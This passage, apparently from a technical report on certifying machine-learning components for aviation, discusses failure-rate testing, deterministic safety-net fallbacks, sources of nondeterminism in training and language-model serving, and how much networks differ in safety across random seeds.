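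Testers can sample rare conditions more heavily if they then weight the results by how often each condition occurs in service. Suppose 2% of approaches take place at night, and a test finds 50 errors in 5,000 night images and 5 errors in 5,000 day images. The estimated error rate in service is 0.02 × 1% + 0.98 × 0.1%, or about 0.12%. A simple random sample of 10,000 images would have contained about 200 night images and perhaps two night errors, too few to estimate the night error rate reliably.

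Nessler and colleagues' paper is a position paper without experiments. They acknowledge that random tests don't measure the risk from deliberate attacks, which use inputs that ordinary operation would hardly ever produce. The results also don't carry over if conditions change or the developer updates the model.

Levy and Perl add a way to set the limit and a method of calculation. In the first stage of their framework, a public authority sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances that the component must withstand. They regard the acceptable probability, like a speed limit, as a value judgement that engineers should not make alone. The authority can divide this probability among conditions according to how often each occurs. If glare is present 1% of the time, failure can be 100 times as likely in glare as in a condition that is always present, and still use the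 same share of the total.

In the second stage, the developer applies two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA disturbs one input at random many times and records the highest score that the network gives to any wrong class. If these scores follow a normal distribution, if necessary after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often a wrong class would score high enough to cause a failure. gRoMA repeats this for many inputs of one category and averages the results. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality to limit how far the average over n inputs can be from the true value:

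P(true rate − measured rate ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²)

Levy and Perl cite encouraging experiments with RoMA. On collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons, where an exact count is possible, its estimates were within 1% of the true probabilities and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. For language models given text with typing errors, the scores often failed the test for a normal distribution, but two estimates, 94.44% and 93.94%, were close to the true values of 94.61% and 93.84%.

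This accuracy is not enough for the limit they propose. Their case study, an automatic emergency braking system, adopts a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, and an error of one percentage point is 10 million times as large. The case study describes the procedure but reports no measurements. They suggest using Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the sample size for 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence but do not give the result, which is ln(100)/(2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. At a million images per second, the test would take about 73,000 years. The sharper formula for tests without any failures would still require 4.6 billion images. The limit is also per hour, whereas the tools estimate a probability per disturbed image, and converting one into the other requires assumptions about how failures in successive images are related.

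gRoMA also examines only inputs that the network classifies correctly before any disturbance. A network that misses 5% of pedestrians in clear conditions could therefore have an excellent score, so the authority would need a separate test of ordinary accuracy. If the scores do not follow a normal distribution, Levy and Perl allow the developer to narrow the range of disturbances until they do. The calculation is then valid for the narrower range, but the network will still encounter the excluded disturbances on the road.

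The framework could work for much less demanding limits. For a limit of one failure in 1,000 images, for example, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2.3 million test images. Under either proposal, testing the component alone is not enough when a failure would be catastrophic.

### Containing errors with a deterministic fallback

A system can be much safer than its learned component if something simpler catches the component's errors. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center test an unusually strict version of this idea in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026). They use ACAS X, a new system that advises pilots on avoiding collisions. Its designers calculated the best advice for every combination of a large set of positions and speeds. The tables fill hundreds of gigabytes, and even a heavily reduced version needs at least 4 gigabytes of memory, while a current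 flight management computer has about half a gigabyte.

Neural networks can compress such a table, but they get some entries wrong. A safety net corrects them in four steps:

1. Train a network to reproduce the table.
2. Run the network on every entry and compare its advice with the table's.
3. Store the correct advice for each entry that the network gets wrong.
4. In flight, look in this list of exceptions first, and use the network only if the current situation is not there.

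The researchers built safety nets for HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source systems for horizontal and vertical avoidance:

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Entries the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks and exceptions together | 4.8 MiB | 223 MiB |
| Time per answer on an ordinary processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

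Both fit into current avionics, and ACAS X needs only one answer per second. The combined system matches the table on every entry, so nobody has to estimate a failure rate for those entries.

This design makes randomness in training harmless. Christensen and colleagues trained each configuration five times and kept the best run for each part of the system. Choosing the best run does not overstate performance, because the test covers every case. A worse run would have lengthened the list of exceptions without changing the advice.

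The guarantee applies only to the entries in the table. Real encounters fall between entries, and the software uses the nearest one. HCAS has 41 values for the other aircraft's bearing, or about one every 9 degrees if they are evenly spaced. The original system interpolated between entries, and an earlier study of safety nets verified whole regions instead of single points. HCAS also fixes both aircraft at one speed. Christensen and colleagues estimate that tables for the full range of operation would have up to 10,000 times as many entries, so the sizes above don't indicate what a production system would need.

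The method also relies on the network being deterministic in flight, because a random network could pass the single check on an entry and still produce wrong advice for it later. And it requires a complete table of right answers, which does not exist for photographs of runways.

For a random component, or one that works with images, the fallback has to check answers as they arrive. Levy and Perl mention such a monitor, which switches to a minimum-risk manoeuvre when conditions leave the certified range. On a landing approach, the monitor could compare the estimated runway position with satellite navigation and make the aircraft climb away if the two disagree. If the component is dangerously wrong on one approach in 10,000 and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of those errors, a dangerous error goes undetected on one approach in 10 million.

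Engineers can verify a simple monitor by conventional means, and the component's randomness then matters much less. But the monitor's miss rate has to be measured on cases in which the component is wrong. If the monitor were another camera system, fog could make both fail at once, and a miss rate measured on ordinary approaches would be far too optimistic. Abstention in randomised smoothing has a similar weakness when used as a warning signal. The classifier abstains when the vote is close, so it gives no warning about an image it consistently misclassifies.

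## Does fixing the seed make a run repeatable?

Fixing the seed is often not enough to make a run repeatable, though developers rely on it when they promise to regenerate a model or to replay a failure in a component that draws random numbers. The seed determines which numbers the generator produces, but the result also depends on how the software uses those numbers and how the computer rounds billions of additions. Both can change with the library or the chip, and on a shared server the rounding can also change with the number of other users.

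### Rounding and the order of additions

Neural networks mostly use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds away the rest. A standard 32-bit number has room for 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Around 100,000,000, the numbers it can represent are 8 apart, so adding 1 changes nothing. The order of a sum then affects its result:

- (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0
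- (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Longer sums can be added in more orders, so they can give more results. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example with eight numbers: 1, 0.01, 0.00001, 0.0000000001 and their negatives. Their true total is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders, in more precise 64-bit arithmetic, produced 102 different totals, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

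A neuron's output can be the sum of thousands of products, so its last digits depend on the order of addition too. But adding the same numbers in the same order gives the same total every time, including any rounding errors. Two runs with the same seed can differ in this way only if something changes the order.

### What changes the order during training

A run's results can vary even with a fixed seed. One cause is atomic addition, which lets a graphics processor's many processing units build up a shared total. Each unit adds its part as soon as it finishes. The hardware ensures that every part is added, but it doesn't control the order, and rounding can make the total depend on the order. Suppose three units hold 100,000,000, 1 and −100,000,000 in single precision. If they finish in that order, the 1 is lost to rounding and the total is 0. If the unit holding the 1 finishes last, the total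 is 1.

In their small digit-reading network, Chen and colleagues found atomic addition behind the very simple operation that adds a constant to each neuron's sum. Programmers can usually avoid atomic addition. To add 100 numbers, for example, five units can each add 20 in a fixed order, and one of them can then add the five subtotals. Thinking Machines Lab reports that this barely slows most neural-network operations.

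The exceptions matter more for training than for inference. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), part of the documentation for a widely used neural-network library, compares four implementations of attention. Language models and some image networks use this operation to relate different parts of their input to each other. All four implementations are deterministic when they calculate an output, but three are nondeterministic by default when they calculate the corrections to the weights, which happens only in training.

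Automatic algorithm selection can also make runs with the same seed differ. Nvidia's cuDNN library has several algorithms for convolution, the basic operation of most image networks. It can time them when it first processes an image of a new size, then use the fastest for the rest of the run. If two algorithms are almost equally fast, a small disturbance can change which one is selected, even on the same machine. The two algorithms may add the same numbers in different orders.

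New software versions can also replace one algorithm with another. PyTorch does not guarantee the same results across releases or platforms, or between CPUs and GPUs, even with identical seeds.

Changing the chip is enough to change the result. In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) compared language-model outputs from two Nvidia data-centre chips, the A100 and the newer H100, and found no exact matches. The comparison covered the model's internal scores as well as its text, and the scores differed by only about 10⁻⁷, so much of the text may have been the same. The researchers work for Eigen Labs, which offers the service they describe and has a commercial interest in showing that its outputs are repeatable, so their report of this limitation is easier to believe.

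### From the last digit to a different network

Training can magnify a difference as small as 10⁻⁷ because each correction depends on the current weights, so a difference at one step affects every later step.

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) isolated how small differences grow during training from all other sources of variation. They trained a network up to a chosen moment, copied it, and changed the copy slightly. They then finished training both with the same shuffles and augmentations, using deterministic arithmetic. Changing a single weight early in training reliably led to a different network, but the same change later did not.

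To decide whether two networks were really different, they mixed the weights in varying proportions, from all of one network to all of the other, and measured the loss of each mixture:

barrier = largest value, for α between 0 and 1, of ℓ(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αℓ(θ) − (1 − α)ℓ(θ′)

Here θ and θ′ are the two sets of weights and ℓ is the loss on the training data. If the barrier is near zero, mixtures of the two work about as well as the originals, and both training runs have in effect reached the same solution. A high barrier means that the runs reached separate solutions, even if the two networks are equally accurate.

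*New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) reports a substantial barrier after an early disturbance of 10⁻⁷. That is about the gap between 1 and the next larger 32-bit floating-point number, so ordinary rounding differences are large enough to have this effect.

Using deterministic arithmetic early in training does the most to keep reruns similar, although a bit-for-bit match requires it throughout. Kwok and colleagues also found that networks already trained on another task were orders of magnitude more stable than those with random starting weights. A developer who updates a runway network by continuing from its existing weights may therefore see less variation than one who starts again. However, stability varied greatly between tasks, and extra training beforehand reduced it for some language models. Using wider, shallower networks and gradually increasing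 the size of the first corrections made training more stable, but it remained sensitive at the start.

### The same seed in different libraries

Even with perfect arithmetic, a seed is only guaranteed to produce the same numbers within one implementation of a generator. In tests published in September 2026, Bertrand and colleagues checked whether four Python packages reproduced the numbers from the reference versions of two generators. The packages were the built-in random module, the numerical library NumPy, PyTorch and TensorFlow.

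Part of the problem with the Mersenne Twister is that libraries use different routines to expand a much smaller seed into the generator's state of 624 integers and an index. Loading the complete state instead made Python's random decimals and the output of NumPy's newer interface match the reference.

PyTorch still gave different decimals. With seed 42, the reference version first produces the integer 1,608,637,542 and divides it by 2³² to get 0.37454. PyTorch starts from the same integer, but keeps only its last 24 binary digits, which make 14,802,022, and divides by 2²⁴ to get 0.88227. Under the earlier rule that sends a photograph to training if its number is below 0.85, the reference version's decimals made in this way put only the third of five photographs into validation. PyTorch's decimals put the first, second and fourth there. (The earlier example used the reference version's more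 precise method, which combines two integers for each decimal and puts only the second photograph into validation.)

Integers caused other mismatches. PyTorch skipped every second integer, which users can recover by requesting 64-bit integers and splitting each one into two 32-bit integers. Python's integers did not match either. Bertrand and colleagues blame an unintended increase in the upper limit, but that diagnosis looks wrong. There are 2³² integers from 0 to 2³² − 1, and Python needs 33 bits to represent that count, so it draws 33 bits at a time and discards results that are too large. Each attempt uses two of the generator's outputs. Applying this rule to the reference stream gives 4,083,286,876 as the first integer, which is the value the researchers observed.

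Philox, the generator that PyTorch uses on graphics processors, scrambles a counter with a key to produce four 32-bit numbers for each counter value. The reference version has a 64-bit key and a 128-bit counter. PyTorch lets users set the key but only half of the counter, because it reserves the other half to give each parallel thread its own stream. Users therefore can't load two of the three standard test states. PyTorch also returns only one of the four numbers that each thread produces. With the third test state, its first number matches the reference version's second, and the rest don't match.

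| Library | Generator | Matches with the same seed | Matches with the same state | Matches with a workaround |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python random, decimals | Mersenne Twister | no | yes | not needed for the state |
| NumPy, older interface | Mersenne Twister | yes | yes | not needed |
| NumPy, newer interface | Mersenne Twister | no | yes | yes, with an undocumented seeding function |
| PyTorch, integers | Mersenne Twister | no | no | yes |
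| PyTorch, decimals | Mersenne Twister | no | no | no |
| NumPy | Philox | no standard seeding | no | yes |
| TensorFlow | Philox | no standard seeding | no | yes |
| PyTorch | Philox | no standard seeding | no | no |

Bertrand and colleagues call some of these differences fundamental flaws, which they are for scientists who need to move an experiment from one library to another. A developer who reruns training with the same version of PyTorch on the same kind of chip still gets the same draws, so the differences are mainly a reason to archive the library itself.

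PyTorch's use of Philox can also produce unexpected results within one library. Bertrand and colleagues describe how each request starts one thread per number, and the next request starts again from the first thread with the counter advanced. Requesting five numbers and then three therefore doesn't give the same eight numbers as requesting eight at once. Changing only the batch size may change which neurons dropout switches off.

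### Batch size in language-model servers

A language-model server can give a user different answers to the same prompt even when its arithmetic is repeatable. At a temperature of zero, a model always picks the most probable next token, so its answer should not depend on random numbers. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then diverged, with 992 saying that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight saying "New York City".

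Thinking Machines Lab points out that a language model normally generates text without atomic addition, which many engineers had blamed for differences between runs. The lab also reports that 1,000 repeats of the same matrix multiplication on a graphics processor gave results identical to the last bit.

The actual cause was the number of requests the server handled at the same time. Servers group requests into batches to use the hardware efficiently. With a large batch, each processing unit can add up whole rows of numbers for different requests. With a small batch, this would leave some units idle, so the software splits each row among several units and combines their subtotals. As LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains, a prompt submitted again may share a batch with different requests, which changes the rounding.

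Thinking Machines Lab demonstrates this with one matrix multiplication. It calculated a row of the result alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, and one entry differed by 1,669. The example is extreme because each entry is the sum of 4,096 products, of up to a million each, that largely cancel out.

Whether such a server is deterministic depends on what counts as its input. Given the same complete set of requests, it produces the same outputs. But a tester who sends one request can't see or record the others, so to the tester the output appears to vary at random. EASA defines determinism as identical outputs for identical inputs, so the applicant has to specify which inputs count before anyone can tell whether the server meets the definition.

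Once one token differs, the rest of the answer usually does too. In *LLM-42*, a study from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. Typically, the two answers to a request matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but for almost no consecutive tokens after it.

The standard remedy is a batch-invariant program, which splits and adds the numbers in the same way whatever the batch size. With it, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. It is slower because it can't adapt to the load. Gond and colleagues found that a popular server program produced 24 to 36% fewer tokens per second when it processed large jobs in this mode. In a separate test with 11 simultaneous requests, switching the mode on for just one of them slowed the whole batch by more than half.

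Two lower-overhead methods rely on the fact that most operations add numbers in a fixed order when the batch size stays the same. Gond and colleagues generate text normally, then check it in blocks of fixed size. If a token fails the check, the server discards the tokens after it and continues from the corrected one. In the worst case, the server recalculated 11% of the tokens.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) processes each prompt alone and then fills every batch up to 256 places with dummy entries. It also ties the random number generator's state to the request instead of its place in the batch, so a request gets the same random numbers wherever it is placed. This method suits busy servers, because with only one real request most of the work is processing dummy entries.

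| Measurement | Ordinary | Batch-invariant | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab: time for 1,000 answers from a small model | 26 s | 42 s, or 55 s before improvements | none |
| Gond and colleagues: tokens per second for 11 requests, one of them deterministic | 931 | 415 | 911 |
| Zhao and colleagues: time per step for 32 requests | 19.4 ms | 88.4 ms | 32.6 ms |

Zhao and colleagues tested their method on only 32 prompts per model, with at most eight tokens per answer. Such a short test would have missed the problem in the Feynman experiment. But they also checked that the probabilities of the chosen tokens matched exactly, which is a much more sensitive test than comparing words. Their guarantee applies only if the hardware, the software and the division of the model among processors stay the same.

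Alves and colleagues report a far smaller slowdown, a 1.8% increase in response time. Their figure isn't directly comparable, because they used different software and tested batches of eight. They report that all outputs matched across 10,000 runs on two H100 machines, including runs with extra background work. If the runs were independent, the mismatch rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. They varied the batch size by only 20%, whereas the load on a public server can vary far more. They also have a commercial interest, so an authority should want someone else to repeat the measurements.

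A runway network that always processes one image at a time avoids the problem because its batch size never changes. A component that classifies a varying number of objects in each image might still be affected, but its developer could fill every batch to a fixed size, as Zhao and colleagues do, and accept some wasted computation.

### What the deterministic settings do

PyTorch lets developers remove much of the variation between runs on one platform, but only through several separate settings. One command seeds PyTorch's own generators on all devices. Python's random module and NumPy each need their own seed, and some programs create extra NumPy generators that NumPy's global seed doesn't affect. Training programs often use several helper processes to load and augment images, and the developer must make sure each one gets a known seed.

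For the arithmetic, one setting stops cuDNN from choosing algorithms by timing them, so it makes the same choice in every run, but the chosen algorithm may itself be nondeterministic. Another setting makes PyTorch use deterministic algorithms wherever it has them, and stop with an error if an operation is known to be nondeterministic and has no deterministic version. By default, this setting also fills newly reserved memory with a known value, in case the program reads it before writing to it.

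An error at this point is useful because it identifies the operation the developer needs to replace. PyTorch can warn instead and continue, but then three of the four attention implementations keep using their default methods, which are nondeterministic in training. A developer who reports "switching on determinism" should therefore say whether the program was set to stop or only to warn.

PyTorch notes that deterministic operations are often slower, but gives no figures. In the Huawei study, they more than doubled training time in the worst case. Thinking Machines Lab mentions a common version of attention that avoids atomic additions in training by doing 40% more arithmetic. Moving to ordinary processors is rarely a good alternative. Chen and colleagues left their largest classifier out of their tests on ordinary processors because training it would have taken more than a week instead of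 hours.

Developers also need saved generator states if training might stop partway. Suppose a run fails after epoch 100 of 275. Starting the generators again from seed 42 would repeat the shuffles and augmentations of the first epochs. To continue the original run, the developer has to restore the weights together with the state of every generator at that moment. A saved state generally works only in the library that produced it, since libraries store the same information in different forms. (Chen and colleagues' record-and-replay method saves the random bytes themselves, so nobody has to find and seed every generator.)

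### What to archive besides the seed

Engineers at Huawei told Chen and colleagues that they already managed their code and data carefully, yet still couldn't reproduce their models. A developer who wants an exact rerun should keep at least the following:

- **Data:** every image and label, the order of the files, and the division into training, validation and test sets, with a hash of each file.
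- **Program:** the exact training code and every setting, including the batch size and the number of helper processes that load images.
- **Generators:** the type of each generator, its seed, and its full state at the start and at every saved copy of the model.
- **Software:** a complete image of the installed software, identified by its hash. Alves and colleagues advise against using a version label, because someone can later attach the same label to different software.
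- **Driver:** the version of the program that operates the graphics processor, which a software image usually doesn't contain.
- **Hardware:** the exact model and number of processors, how the work was divided among them, and whether memory error correction was on.
- **Arithmetic:** the number format, the deterministic settings, the chosen implementation of attention, and any environment variables that affect them.
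- **Checkpoints:** hashes of the weights at regular intervals. If a rerun fails to match, these show roughly when the two runs separated.

Some items may turn out not to matter. Alves and colleagues got identical outputs with different numbers of graphics processors of the same type, but they were running inference with their own software, and a developer can't assume the same holds for training. Recording a setting takes almost no effort, and without the record it could be impossible to work out ten years later which setting caused a mismatch.

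The best check is to repeat the run from the archive alone, on a second machine of the same type, before the first is retired. Until someone does this, the list is only a guess at what the run depended on.

### Embedded graphics processors

Exact agreement is harder to achieve in the aircraft, because an embedded graphics processor usually has a different design from the one used for training. Even two of Nvidia's data-centre chips produced different results. The developer therefore needs a tolerance for the difference between the trained and onboard models, as Valot and colleagues propose for embedded code.

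The onboard processor should still give the same output each time it runs the same program on the same input. But tools that prepare a network for a particular chip often time several algorithms and keep the fastest, much as cuDNN does. On a small board, heat and power limits affect the timings, so preparing the same network twice can produce two programs that round differently. The developer should prepare the network once, test the resulting file, and install copies of that file in every aircraft.

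Closed software makes it harder to show that a fixed seed makes a run repeatable. Alves and colleagues note that Nvidia's main mathematical libraries are proprietary, so outsiders can't inspect them for atomic additions. They wrote replacements for some operations, which ran at 95 to 99% of the original speed on the H100. An avionics supplier could do the same for an embedded chip, but would have to verify the replacements and might have no deterministic version to start from.

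Memory faults are another source of variation. Alves and colleagues traced some of their varying outputs to faulty memory, and solved the problem by making sure error correction was on. Some embedded boards lack error correction, and cosmic radiation disturbs memory more often at cruising altitude than on the ground.

Repeated tests on an idle board can also miss variation that appears only when other programs compete for the processor, because the order of atomic additions depends on timing. The developer should repeat the tests with the same images while the rest of the avionics software is running. Even 10,000 identical outputs would leave the same 3-in-10,000 uncertainty as the EigenAI tests, which is too large for a serious failure condition. The developer therefore also has to show from the program itself that it uses a fixed algorithm, a fixed batch size and no atomic additions. If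 the chip maker won't provide the information needed to show this, a small network can run on an ordinary embedded processor instead. Generated C code then sets out the order of the additions, and the developer can check that the compiler keeps it.

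## How much do models that differ only in their seed differ in safety?

A developer who can repeat a training run exactly still doesn't know whether another seed would have produced a safer network. Researchers have mostly compared networks that differ only in their seed by their accuracy on ordinary test images, where the differences are small. On unusual images and in certified robustness, the differences can be many times larger.

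### Accuracy on ordinary test images

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds. Its accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 percentage points, and ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. On ImageNet, Picard could run only 50 seeds for each network. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used design, ranged from 75.25% to 75.69%, with a standard deviation of 0.10 points.

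Picard warns that researchers may mistake a lucky seed for a better method, since many treat a half-point gain on ImageNet as a real improvement. But the gap between the best and worst seed grows with the number of seeds tried, so the standard deviation is a better measure of how much the seed matters. Fifty draws from a bell curve typically span about 4.5 standard deviations, and 10,000 draws about 7.7. Given Picard's standard deviations, we would expect gaps of 0.45 points for 50 seeds and 1.8 points for 10,000, almost exactly what Picard found. Picard acknowledges that the ImageNet figure is probably too low, because all 50 runs started from the same pretrained weights and the seed affected only the last layer's starting weights and the later training.

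Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, examined whether seeds that give above-average accuracy on one set of images also do so on another. Jordan trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 for 64 epochs each and compared their accuracy on two halves of the test set. The best quarter of the networks on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the single best network on the first half was no better than average on the second.

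The reason is that the networks make their mistakes almost independently. For example, 36.2% of them classified one particular image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of the networks would get both right, and the actual share was 21.83%. A network's test score is therefore like the number of heads in 10,000 tosses of differently weighted coins, which varies even if no network is better than any other. Jordan gives a formula that removes this noise:

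variance of true error = n/(n − 1) × [variance of test error − (1/n²) × sum of eᵢ(1 − eᵢ)]

Here n is the number of test images, and eᵢ is the share of networks that get image i wrong. The true error, which is the error rate over all images of the same kind, had an estimated standard deviation of 0.033 points, compared with about 0.15 for the error on the test set. The seed therefore has almost no effect on the overall accuracy of a network that is trained to convergence and then used in the conditions it was trained on.

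### Accuracy on unusual images

The networks differ much more when the images change. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 from scratch, changing only the seed, and tested them on altered ImageNet photographs:

| Test images | Average accuracy (%) | Standard deviation between seeds (points) |
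|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.9 | 0.1 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 | 2.4 |

Each test used 50,000 images, so independent mistakes could produce a spread of at most 0.2 points on the pixelated images. Nearly all of the 2.4-point spread must therefore reflect real differences between the networks. A network's accuracy on the unaltered images was also a poor predictor of its accuracy on the altered ones.

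D'Amour and colleagues call the cause underspecification. Many different networks solve the training problem equally well, and the seed helps determine which one training produces. More data and a larger network did not remove the problem. In 30 copies of a much larger classifier, all started from the same extensively pretrained weights, the spread was only 0.8 points on pixelated images but 1.9 points on images with altered contrast. Jordan later found a similar pattern. Across 1,000 ImageNet networks, the estimated true spread was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object.

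D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect eye disease caused by diabetes, then tested them on pictures from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. The networks' ability to separate diseased from healthy eyes varied more between seeds on the new camera than on the standard test set. Two of the networks stated their confidence with almost identical reliability on the four familiar cameras, but differed clearly on the fifth. An aircraft developer who replaces a runway camera without retraining the network could find the same thing, and tests with the old camera would not have shown which seed was better for the new one.

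Their evidence from skin photographs is weaker. Ten networks for diagnosing skin conditions differed from each other more on some skin types than overall, but the extra variation was larger than chance would easily explain for only one of the four types tested (p = 0.03). With four tests, at least one result that strong would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

More recent work has examined what this variation means for comparisons between models. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, collected results from medical imaging, where the standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.002 to 0.024 on scores that run from 0 to 1. They add this variation to the usual uncertainty about which of two models, A and B, is better:

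SE² = SE_test² + δ_A² + δ_B²

SE_test is the uncertainty from the limited number of patients, and δ_A and δ_B are the standard deviations between seeds. If both standard deviations are 0.01, their combined uncertainty is 0.014 however many patients there are. The observed difference must then be at least 0.023 for the chance of a wrong ranking to be below 5%. A developer who trains an old and a new version once each therefore can't attribute a one-point improvement to the new version's data or design.

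The model probably overestimates the problem, because the reported spreads come from test sets of only 16 to 188 cases. According to Jordan's argument, part of such a spread is noise from the small test set, and SE_test already includes that noise. Sanchez and colleagues expect less overall variation on larger test sets, though they think it may remain substantial within groups of patients.

*Managing Randomness to Enable Reproducible Machine Learning* (Ahmed and Lofstead, 2022) reports much larger differences but provides little evidence about the seed. The accuracy of 100 small neural networks for predicting heart disease ranged from 38% to 82%, and each run also divided the 303 patients differently between training and testing. The division of the data alone can produce a wide range. In the same experiment, the accuracy of Naive Bayes, which normally uses no random numbers to fit its model,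 ranged from 45% to 62% on another small data set.

### Certified robustness across ten seeds

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, studied a property closer to what a certifier might require. They trained ten small networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and ten on pictures of the surface of Mars, labelled by whether they show frost. Within each group, the networks differed only in their seed. They reduced the Mars pictures to 28 by 28 greyscale pixels, the size of the MNIST images, and stopped training each network once it reached 99.4% test accuracy on digits or 84% on frost.

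For each network, Le and Cao took the first 100 test images and tried to prove that its answer would stay the same if no pixel value changed by more than ε. They used alpha-beta-CROWN, a program that has won the main competition for neural-network verifiers every year since 2021. It works directly from the weights, whereas randomised smoothing samples noisy copies of an image. The program calculates upper and lower limits on each neuron's output over all the permitted images at once, and uses these to calculate limits on the class scores. The proof is complete if, within those limits, no other class can outscore the network's original answer. If the limits are too loose to show this, the program splits the problem into cases, such as a certain neuron being active or inactive, and calculates tighter limits for each. Le and Cao allowed five minutes per image.

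The standard deviation in accuracy was 0.057 points for the digit networks and 0.198 points for the frost networks. Certified robustness varied far more. The last column compares each network's result on the first 50 images with its result on the other 50:

| Images | ε | Average certified robustness (%) | Standard deviation between seeds (points) | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
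| Digits | 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 | 0.989 |
| Digits | 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 | 0.986 |
| Digits | 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 | 0.966 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3 | 6.0 | 0.834 |
| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 67.5 | 4.9 | 0.416 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1 | 5.9 | 0.311 |
| Mars frost | 0.0007 | 55.8 | 6.3 | 0.455 |
| Mars frost | 0.0008 | 48.4 | 6.0 | 0.576 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1 | 11.8 | 0.733 |

(Another passage of the paper gives the correlations as 96.3% and 45.5%. The first figure matches none of the detailed results, and the paper's own summary uses the lowest values in the table, 96.6% and 31.1%.)

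The gap between the best and worst digit networks reached 83 points. A developer who offered only accuracies as evidence for EASA's objective on stable learning algorithms would have missed this gap. The high correlations also show that the digit networks really differ, since a network with many proofs on one half of the images had many on the other. For frost, the result depends more on which images the researchers used. But ten networks are too few to measure a correlation well, and the lowest, 0.311, is compatible with a true value from about −0.4 to 0.8.

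The spread depends heavily on ε. The verifier can certify nearly every image for every network if ε is tiny and almost none if it is large, so the networks can differ widely only in between. For digits, the average share of images certified falls from 82% to 22% as ε rises from 0.006 to 0.008, or by about 30 points for every 0.001. A spread of 28.9 points therefore corresponds to a spread of about 0.001, or 14%, in the size of change that the networks tolerate. The 28.9 points matter to the certifier if a safety requirement fixes ε at 0.007, but the 14% describes the networks more fairly if ε was chosen only to compare them.

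The spread in accuracy is small partly because Le and Cao stopped every run at the same accuracy. The other spread is uncertain because they used only ten seeds, and for digits at ε = 0.007 the true standard deviation could plausibly be as low as 20 points. A certified answer can still be wrong, as with randomised smoothing, and the frost networks are wrong on about 16% of images.

Le and Cao also tested only one small design, with ordinary training. Developers who need proofs often use training methods that make networks easier to certify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes one such network that was certifiably correct on 66% of CIFAR-10 photographs at an ε of 2/255, or about 0.008. Le and Cao's results don't show how much such networks vary between seeds.

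When a verifier cannot prove that a network is robust on an image, it may have found a small change that alters the answer, or it may have run out of time. Across the six specially trained networks that Ladner and colleagues describe, alpha-beta-CROWN ran out of time on 1.3% to 14.3% of images, even with 1,000 seconds for each. Some of the spread that Le and Cao found may therefore come from networks that are harder to verify but no less robust, though a certifier would lack the proof in either case.

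Le and Cao compare their spreads with the improvements reported in 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which gives confidence intervals. The two largest improvements were 9.85 and 8.5 points. The spread for digits is clearly larger than both. For frost, they tested only the largest of the six spreads, 11.8 points, and found it significantly larger than 8.5 (p = 0.0456) but not than 9.85. Choosing the largest of six makes the evidence look stronger than it is, and the other five spreads were all 6.3 points or less. The 11 papers also used different data and training methods. The comparison is a good reason for researchers to repeat their experiments with several seeds, but it doesn't show that the published improvements aren't real.

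### Choosing the best seed

If seeds differ this much, a developer could train ten networks and install the one with the most proofs. Le and Cao reject this as tuning the seed on the test set. They add that a large gain from changing a random number gives little reason to believe the network has learned the real structure of the problem. By contrast, Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, recommends that researchers optimise the seed like any other setting, such as the learning rate. Bethard is concerned about other habits, including using a single fixed seed for replicability. More than half of the 85 language-processing papers in that survey used seeds in ways Bethard considers risky.

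The developer can reasonably reply to Le and Cao that a proof holds for the network it was made on. If the verifier has proved that the seventh network gives the same answer for every small change to a certain photograph, that remains true however many other networks the developer trained and discarded. But the percentage of images with proofs is a less reliable guide to results on new images. As with test accuracy, the winning network's percentage is probably partly due to luck and will tend to be lower on the next 100 images.

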